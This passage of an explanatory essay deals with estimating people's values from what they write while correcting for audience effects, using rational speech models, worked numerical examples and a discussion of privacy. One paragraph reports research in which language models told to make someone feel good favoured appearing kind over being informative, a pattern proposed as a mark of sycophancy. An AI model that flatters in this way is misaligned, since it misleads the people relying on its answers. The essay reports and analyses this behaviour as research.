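Few listeners may think that far. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which an extension of the framework best described how much weight people give to advice, depending on the adviser's motives. But it cites evidence that listeners don't guard against speakers who anticipate and exploit their reasoning.

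### Elections instead of poems

Most people want others to like their poem, so Ann knows what would please Bob. But somebody giving an opinion about an election may not know what the listener wants to hear. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025) replaces the goal of pleasing the listener with that of avoiding disagreement. In this model, the speaker has a rough idea of the listener's opinion and is penalized to the extent that a remark signals a different one. A vague word such as "interesting" is therefore safe, because it conflicts with hardly any opinion.

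*Indirectness as a path to common ground management* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025) describes an experiment in which 98 people chose indirect remarks more often when they had a social goal and when the two speakers' opinions differed. Another 269 people read short exchanges and guessed the second speaker's opinion. If Alex calls a result amazing and Bo calls it "interesting", Bo probably dislikes it, but if Alex calls it awful, the same reply suggests that Bo is fairly pleased. A program that scored only Bo's reply would give it the same rating in both cases.

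Readers' inferences also depend on whether they support the speaker. Gotzner (2026), in *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?*, showed 120 American voters short statements attributed to Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. If a politician calls something "likely", a listener may infer that it isn't certain, since the politician could have said "certain". Voters drew such inferences more often when the statement was attributed to their own party's candidate. The listener in the formulas reasons about unused words in the same way, and this reasoning seems to depend on trust. Two readers could therefore interpret the same political post differently even if they agreed on what every word meant.

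### From a talk to a post about justice

When Jonas praises a poor talk, he puts Marit's feelings ahead of telling her the truth, which is some evidence of what he values. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the 2020 model's weights to study such priorities, fitting the model to answers that Claude, Gemini and GPT models gave in the same kinds of scenes. Prompts to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected directions, and further than the same instructions had shifted people's.

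When told to make someone feel good, the models showed a high weight on looking kind but low weights on informing and pleasing. Murthy and colleagues had proposed this combination as a mark of sycophancy. The distinction between wanting to look kind and being kind is useful for human writers too. However, the researchers had asked for flattery and did not check whether the pattern also identifies models that flatter without being told to.

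The weights apply to only one type of situation. Jonas might spare a friend's feelings about a talk and still be blunt about a safety report, so a single kind remark doesn't show that he ranks kindness above honesty in general.

The framework is harder to apply to a post about justice, because the listener's conclusion depends on what else the speaker could have said. In the example, Marit was 70% sure that Jonas found the talk strong when he was blunt and called it "good". If he couldn't say "okay", he would have to call half of all middling talks "good", and she would be only 58% sure. Someone writing about justice could choose countless other sentences, write about another subject or write nothing. Scontras and colleagues note that researchers have no settled method for deciding which alternatives to include.

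A short list of phrases can misrepresent how people word feedback. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, repeated the task but let respondents choose their own wording. Of 1,248 replies from people and language models, 42% used the kind of phrase Yoon and colleagues studied, and only 35 (under 3%) used the "wasn't terrible" type. Many language-model replies to weak work paired a compliment with a suggestion. The models also hedged more than people did when the work was good, so a listener who treated hedging as hidden criticism would wrongly infer a low opinion of it.

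A language model could in principle supply the missing alternatives by listing what else a writer might have posted. Murthy and colleagues tried something similar for feedback, but smaller models did not produce remarks covering the full range from bad to good, and the probabilities the models gave to those remarks caused further problems. Stronger models may do better at both, but someone would still have to check that the list resembles what the writer considered saying.

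A post can also have aims that these formulas leave out. Marit wants her colleagues to donate, which is different from wanting them to know how generous she is. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated speakers who cared about what listeners would do. These speakers told the truth only about a third of the time, usually exaggerating whatever would lead the listener to a good choice. Their listeners chose the best option about 75% of the time, compared with 50% when the speaker only wanted to inform. An exaggerated appeal for the food bank could likewise come from somebody who cares deeply about the people it feeds. Other phrases may involve little calculation. *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* models polite wording as partly a matter of what is usual in a community, and "everyone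 who can give should give" may be as much a habit of speech as a strategy.

The experiments also gave Ann's opinion as a number of hearts, and the formulas assume that she knows it. Marit's concern for justice has no such rating, and she may be wrong about it herself. If she makes a strong statement, the probability that the formulas assign to conviction rather than a wish to please depends on what the reader already assumed about people like her. To replace that assumption with evidence, the reader would need more of her writing, ideally for people who want to hear different things.

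## Estimating values with a model of the audience

Given Marit's posts, her messages to an old friend and some information about what each reader likes to hear, a model could estimate how far she adjusts the values she expresses to suit her readers, and subtract that adjustment from her scores. Such an audience-conditioned model treats a text as depending on both the writer's values and the intended audience.

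No published system seems to do this whole task for values. Koo and colleagues come closest by building a separate profile for each relationship, but they don't estimate a value behind the profiles or how sensitive a person is to readers. They note that earlier systems produce one profile per person, and Epstein and colleagues add that such systems assume each text has a single correct value label. In *AI and My Values*, every text had the same reader, a chatbot.

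*Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023) does model the audience, but to produce text rather than interpret it. Its program plans a description of a picture, predicts whether a particular listener, such as one who knows only indoor scenes, would pick out the right picture, and rewords the description if not. Unlike Marit, the program adapts to what listeners know rather than what they approve of.

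The model set out here is therefore an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

### Scores, pulls and sensitivity

For a single value, such as benevolence, the model assumes that

score = value + sensitivity × pull + error

where

- the score is how strongly a text expresses benevolence, on a seven-point scale;
- the value is how much benevolence matters to the writer;
- the pull is how strongly the audience favours benevolent statements, from 0 for no influence to 1 for the writer's public readers, and below 0 for friends who mock do-gooders;
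- the sensitivity is how many points this writer adds when the pull is 1;
- the error covers everything else, including the scorer's mistakes.

The model first needs a label for each text's likely audience. A chat log shows who received a message, but for a public post it is safer to ask writers whom they had in mind.

The model then needs a score for each text from a scorer that isn't told who the reader was. A scorer told that Marit was writing to her manager might discount her praise of generosity, and the model would discount it again. Koo and colleagues replaced all names with generic labels before their language model processed the chats, partly for privacy. This would also help here, although a message that begins "Dear Mum" still reveals who the reader is.

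An audience's influence on the values a writer expresses is harder to estimate. One clue is what the audience itself writes. Borenstein and colleagues compared values in Reddit posts with survey data and found a rank correlation of 0.55 across American states. Their comparison across countries was less successful, perhaps because Reddit users differ from the people who answer surveys.

Writers also respond to what they think readers want, which may not be what readers actually want. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people presented themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them, because they believed that AI gives more weight to analytical traits. The shift reversed when the researchers asked people to write down why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Since the assessor was the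 same, only people's beliefs about it can explain the change.

Asking writers what they think their readers value might therefore be a better way to estimate the pull. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) collected similar data by having participants select and rank values for the same situations from their own perspective and from the one they attributed to their community. If Marit ranks security first for herself but thinks her community would rank benevolence first, the difference is a reasonable first estimate of the pull she feels.

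### Two writers with the same public score

Suppose Marit and her colleague Ana both write public posts that score 5.0 on benevolence. The pull of the public audience is 1, so all the model knows about each woman is that

value + sensitivity = 5.0

A value of 3.8 and a sensitivity of 1.2 would fit, and so would a value of 4.8 and a sensitivity of 0.2. More public posts would make the estimate of 5.0 more precise but could not separate the value from the sensitivity.

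Suppose the model also has messages that each woman sent to a close friend, an audience with a pull of 0.25. Marit's messages score 4.1 and Ana's 4.85. The pull is 0.75 lower for the friend than for the public audience, and Marit's score is 0.9 lower, so her sensitivity is 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2. Subtracting 1.2 from her public score leaves 3.8.

| Writer | Public score | Score with a friend | Sensitivity | Corrected value |
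|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marit | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Ana | 5.0 | 4.85 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

The corrected values are one point apart, although the public posts look equally generous. Subtracting the same amount from both scores would have missed this difference.

The calculation assumes that only the audience changed. If Marit writes publicly about charity and tells her friend about work, the estimate of her sensitivity to the audience will include the effect of the change in topic. A change of role can cause the same error. The calculation also assumes that doubling the pull doubles what a writer adds, which can't be true near the top of the scale.

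The scorer can also distort the result. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a language model inferred users' personality traits from their stated preferences. It recognised high traits perfectly, but its accuracy on low traits was only 0 to 40%. The paper attributes this to training on human feedback, which may lead models to treat a low score, such as a preference for routine over new experiences, as unflattering. If a scorer of values had the same bias and gave Marit's messages 4.6 instead of 4.1, her sensitivity would come out at 0.53 and her value at 4.47, which would hide most of her own flattering self-presentation.

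### What the correction costs in precision

With these two pulls, the formula for the corrected value simplifies to

corrected value = 4/3 × score with a friend − 1/3 × public score

If the errors in the two scores are independent and equally large, the variance of the error in the corrected value is (4/3)² + (1/3)² = 1.89 times that of a single score. If a score based on one text has a typical error of 0.5 points, the 95% margin of error is about 1.0 for a single score and 1.35 for the corrected value, so the one-point difference between Marit and Ana could easily be due to chance. With ten texts per audience, the margin for the corrected value falls to about 0.43.

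The audiences also need to differ a lot. If the second reader had a pull of 0.75 instead of 0.25, the error variance would be 25 times that of a single score.

A model can do better by fitting many writers together. Suppose sensitivities average 0.7 across writers, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With one text per audience, Marit's estimated sensitivity of 1.2 is unreliable, so the model lowers it to 0.81, most of the way to the average, and raises Ana's to 0.59. Their corrected values become 4.04 and 4.56, closer together than before.

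The table compares four ways of estimating values across such a group of writers. It gives the mean squared error of each, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value.

| Estimate | One text per audience | Ten texts per audience |
|---|---|---|
| Public score, uncorrected | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Score with a friend, uncorrected | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Each writer corrected separately | 0.47 | 0.05 |
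| All writers fitted together | 0.20 | 0.04 |

With little text, estimating people's values from what they write to friends is more accurate than correcting each writer separately for audience effects. The correction becomes worthwhile with more text, or with many writers fitted together. However, fitting writers together treats unusual people as more typical than they are, so someone who never adjusts to readers will have their scores lowered to correct for flattery they didn't write.

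A model should report these margins along with its estimates. Koo and colleagues already do so for each profile, and they allow for the fact that some conversations count more than others. In the earlier example of Marit's chats with her sister, the two conversations had weights of 0.72 and 0.20. For the margin of error, they count as

(0.72 + 0.20)² ÷ (0.72² + 0.20²) = 1.5 conversations

### Where is the pull zero?

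The corrections above took the friend's pull to be 0.25 and the public pull to be 1. The texts alone can't confirm this. If one adds a constant *c* to every pull and subtracts *c* × sensitivity from each writer's value, the predicted scores stay the same:

(value − *c* × sensitivity) + sensitivity × (pull + *c*) = value + sensitivity × pull

The table shows what different choices do to the two writers. Every row fits all four scores perfectly.

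| Added to every pull | Public pull | Friend's pull | Marit's value | Ana's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 4.1 | 4.85 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

Marit's estimated value ranges from 3.2 to 5.6, while Ana's varies much less because she is less sensitive. In the first row, even the public disapproves of benevolent talk, and Marit is estimated to be more benevolent than Ana. That is implausible for an office with a food bank appeal, but it is consistent with the scores.

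Adding more audiences doesn't help, because the same constant can be added to their pulls too. Choosing between the rows requires an anchor, meaning outside evidence about where the pull is zero.

Statistical software may hide this problem. If a program assumes that values and sensitivity are unrelated across writers, it will report a definite answer, because only one constant satisfies that assumption. With data from only Marit and Ana, the constant would be −1 and the benevolence estimate would be 5.0 for both. But the assumption is doubtful, because people who value conformity probably adjust to their readers more than others do, so sensitivity should be related to at least that value.

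### Gifts, anonymous texts and friends as anchors

An anchor doesn't have to use the same scale as the texts. Suppose a third writer, Lea, scores 4.0 in public and 3.85 with a friend, so her sensitivity is 0.2. Marit and Lea can each anonymously give part of a 100-euro prize to a food bank, and both give 38 euros. If equal gifts indicate equal values, the pulls in the model should be set so that the two women's estimated values are equal.

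| Public pull | Friend's pull | Marit's value | Lea's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 4.1 | 3.85 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Only the middle row does. Gifts also depend on income, mood and opinions about food banks, so in practice the model would need hundreds of writers instead of two. These influences would average out as long as they were unrelated to sensitivity.

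The method fails if sensitive people give more even when nobody is watching, perhaps because they imagine the researchers' approval. The model would then place the zero at whatever pull remained in the gift. In general, the error in a writer's value is

remaining pull × sensitivity

With a remaining pull of 0.25, the error is 0.3 for Marit and 0.05 for Ana. An imperfect anchor therefore leaves the largest errors in the estimates that most need correcting.

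Choices involving real money are probably the best available anchors, because making oneself look good in them costs money and brings no credit. But nobody seems to have used them yet to anchor an estimate of values from text. They are also easier to design for benevolence than for tradition or self-direction.

Anonymous writing is more convenient, since the same scorer can rate it. People admit to more when they are anonymous, but Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) point out in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* that more admissions of socially inappropriate attitudes don't prove that the answers are more accurate. People who can't be held to their answers also have less reason to think about them.

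Anonymity may also replace one audience with another. Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, pooled 13 articles and found that anonymous people conformed slightly more to the norms of their group, with an average effect of 0.16. The effect was 0.33 when anonymity meant that people couldn't see each other. One explanation is that people who don't stand out as individuals think of themselves more as group members. If Marit wrote anonymously in a forum whose members despise charity, they might influence her even though her manager wouldn't. The pull could then be negative, and a model that assumed it was zero would underestimate her benevolence.

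The typical correlation between friends' reports of people's values and people's own accounts rose above 0.65 when Dobewall and colleagues allowed for measurement error. But a friend has mostly seen how Marit behaves with friends, so the friend's report may contain the same pull of 0.25 as her messages.

Friends' reports aren't clearly less flattering than self-reports, either. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, compared average self-ratings of the Big Five with ratings by others and found almost no difference (−0.038 standard deviations). People may on average be honest about their personalities, or their friends may be as generous to them as they are to themselves. Either way, replacing self-reports with friends' reports would hardly change average personality scores, and we can't assume it would change average scores for values.

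Likes are a fourth possibility. In the mathematical model in *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), people sometimes post an opinion they don't hold because it is popular, but the likes they give show what they prefer. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from observed behaviour. It is also more believable where likes are private, since Marit might like her manager's post about charity because he will see it.

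### Throwaway accounts as a source of data

Some people already write for both kinds of reader. Reddit users who want to discuss something sensitive often open a throwaway, a temporary account that other people shouldn't be able to connect with their main one. Their throwaway posts might show what they say when little of their reputation is at stake.

Guo and Caine (2025), in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, show that posts from throwaway accounts would be difficult to use. They searched for usernames containing "throwaway" or a variant, and for posts whose writers said they were using such an account, then checked the posts by hand. This method misses anyone who used a temporary account with an ordinary name without saying so. Throwaway accounts are also rare, appearing in only 106 of 36,514 records of moderators' actions from 2019, and they contain little text. Guo and Caine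 cite earlier research in which 96.3% were used three times or fewer.

Some posts also disappear before researchers can collect them. Guo and Caine found that posts from throwaway accounts had about 72% higher odds of removal, with a plausible range of 26% to 128%, after adjusting for the type of forum and post. Their example of a removed throwaway post is an advertisement for sexual images, which would tell a researcher little about anyone's values. But if moderators also remove sincere posts that offend a forum, the remaining posts will make anonymous writers look more agreeable than they are.

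People also choose when to use throwaway accounts. Guo and Caine cite a finding that conservatives are more likely to use them in forums for groups such as Asian Americans. A sample of throwaway posts therefore contains many posts by people who expect disapproval, on the subjects where they expect it most. Guo and Caine also cite research that found throwaway comments get more replies and higher scores from readers than comments from ordinary accounts. People whose reputations are protected by a throwaway account can still want readers' approval.

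The biggest obstacle is that the model needs both throwaway and ordinary posts from the same person. Comparing throwaway posts with other people's ordinary posts would mix up differences between audiences with differences between writers. Volunteers could share their own throwaway posts, but they might leave out the most revealing ones.

Researchers might instead try to match accounts without asking their owners. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to each other or to real identities at scale, using only publicly available tools. The risk of being matched rises with each personal detail a user posts, so a throwaway account with two posts is harder to match than one with years of history. But matching would remove the protection that made people willing to write, and once they knew, throwaway posts would stop being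 useful as an anchor.

### A test the correction could fail

Researchers could test the correction by asking several hundred volunteers to write about the same topics for different readers, such as the public, a close friend and a group that mocks do-gooders. The readers would have to be real, because volunteers don't need to impress an invented one. Assigning topics and readers at random would keep researchers from mistaking a change of topic for sensitivity to the reader.

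The researchers would fit the model on some audiences and predict each writer's scores for one they had held back. The choice of that audience matters. Suppose the simpler rival is a model that gives everyone the average sensitivity of 0.7. For relatives with a pull of 0.6, both models predict a score of about 4.5 for Marit, so the result could hardly favour either. For the group that mocks do-gooders, with a pull of −0.5, they disagree:

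| Writer | Prediction with individual sensitivity | Prediction with average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Marit | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Ana | 4.7 | 4.1 |

If the second column proved more accurate across many writers, it would not be worth estimating each person's sensitivity. The researchers could also swap sensitivities between writers, as with the digital twins. If the model captures anything about individuals, the swap should make its predictions worse.

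Success with new audiences would still not locate the zero, because all four rows of the earlier table give the same predictions for any audience. Locating it requires data on behaviour. A few weeks later, the volunteers could make several unobserved choices that require giving something up, such as dividing a prize between themselves, a charity and savings. The researchers would use some of these choices to set the anchor and the rest for the test. Spreading the choices over several situations would reduce the influence of any one motive.

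The corrected values would have to predict the remaining choices better than uncorrected scores from messages to friends do, because predicting them better than public posts do would be too easy a test. Suppose the corrected values correlate with the choices at 0.40, the uncorrected message scores correlate with them at 0.30, and the two estimates correlate with each other at 0.8. A study of about 270 people would then have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two correlations.

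The researchers should also decide beforehand whether the model is supposed to predict what people do alone or what they stand behind in public, which would need a test like Jonas's ballot. Otherwise they could pick whichever made the model look better.

### Writers who know about the correction

The worked correction gives the friend's messages a weight of 4/3 and the public post a weight of −1/3, so Marit's corrected value rises when she sounds more generous to her friend or less generous in public. If she knew this and wanted an employer to think her generous, she could raise the value from 3.8 to 5.0 by writing to her friend as warmly as she writes in public. If she also toned down her public post to 4.0, the value would rise to 5.33.

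Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this kind of problem in general. Someone has to make a decision about people, such as how to rank them, from data that those people can manipulate. In their model,

what a person shows = natural action + *m* × *β* × gaming ability

The natural action is what the person would do if the decision didn't depend on it. Gaming ability is how much the person responds to incentives, *m* is how easy the data are to manipulate, and *β* is how much weight the decision-maker gives the data. This model has the same form as the audience model, with *m* × *β* as the pull, except that the decision-maker partly determines the pull through *β*.

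In Frankel and Kartik's example, *m* is 1 and natural actions and gaming ability vary equally and independently. A naive decision-maker collects honest data and gives them full weight, a *β* of 1. People then start to exaggerate, and the best weight for the new data is 0.5. At that weight they exaggerate less, so the best weight rises to 0.8. The adjustments settle at about 0.68, where the best weight for the data is the one already in use.

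Frankel and Kartik prove that the decision-maker can do better by committing to an even lower weight. In this example, the average squared error is

(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴

The first part comes from giving the data too little weight and the second from people's exaggeration.

| Weight on the data | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the data) | 1.00 |
| 1 (naive) | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (after repeated adjustment) | 0.32 |
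| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.29 |

Using the naive weight is as bad as ignoring the data. The best weight is 0.59, but once people have responded to it, their data are reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.74, so the decision-maker will be tempted to raise the weight. Competition adds to the temptation, because an employer that makes less use of applicants' data than its rivals do is at a disadvantage. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could help in such a market.

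Their result assumes that the decision-maker wants to know the natural action. If an employer cared mainly about an applicant's skill at pleasing customers, exaggeration might be informative, and the advice could reverse.

Adaptation could also harm people who have nothing to do with the decision. Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) shows that letting more observers see what people do can make their behavior less informative to those who could already see it. If Marit writes to her friend with an employer's model in mind, her friend learns less about her too.

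Writers can react to a correction without knowing its details. Goergen and colleagues asked people how they approach tasks and scored their answers from 1 to 7 for analytical thinking. The average was 5.42 when nobody mentioned an assessment, 5.60 when people expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. In exploratory analyses, those who expected an AI also placed less emphasis on ethical and social considerations than those who expected a human. These considerations are closer to values than analytical thinking is, so the result suggests that announcing an automatic value profile could change the values people express.

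The safest texts are therefore ones that people wrote before they had any reason to expect a correction. But such texts go out of date as people change, and using them without permission is another problem.

### Inferring what somebody chose not to show

Any estimate of values from text goes beyond what the writer said, but correcting for the audience also means trying to undo the writer's choice about what to show. When Marit writes one thing to her colleagues and another to her friend, she may be protecting her job or her privacy, or sparing someone's feelings. Giving her manager the corrected 3.8 takes that choice away. The same calculation could endanger the teenager in a strict religious village. If the anchor is wrong, the manager gets a false number that looks more trustworthy than the post it replaced.

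The estimate of sensitivity is also personal information. Someone who knew that Marit moves 1.2 points towards her readers and Ana only 0.2 would know that Marit was easier to pressure.

Koo and colleagues show how a system can limit some of these risks. Their software read the exported chat files in the participant's browser and uploaded messages only after the participant had seen a preview and agreed. The language model ran on university-controlled servers, and the researchers deleted the message text after scoring it. Participants received their own profiles and could inspect the conversations they were based on.

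But the language model also reads other people's messages in a chat. Marit can agree to share her own messages, but her friend never agreed to help measure how much Marit flatters people. A stricter system could also ask the friend, or score Marit's messages alone and accept more mistakes about their context. Text from a throwaway account needs particular care, because the writer took an extra step to keep it separate.

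Consent also means less when people can be penalized for refusing. If most applicants for a job hand over their private chats, an employer may assume that those who refuse have something to hide. Allowing the correction would be reasonable when people want to learn about themselves, or when volunteers contribute to research that reports only group results. An employer, insurer or political campaign that wants a corrected profile of a particular person has a much weaker case, because that person would be the one harmed by any error and may have had good reasons for writing differently to different readers.
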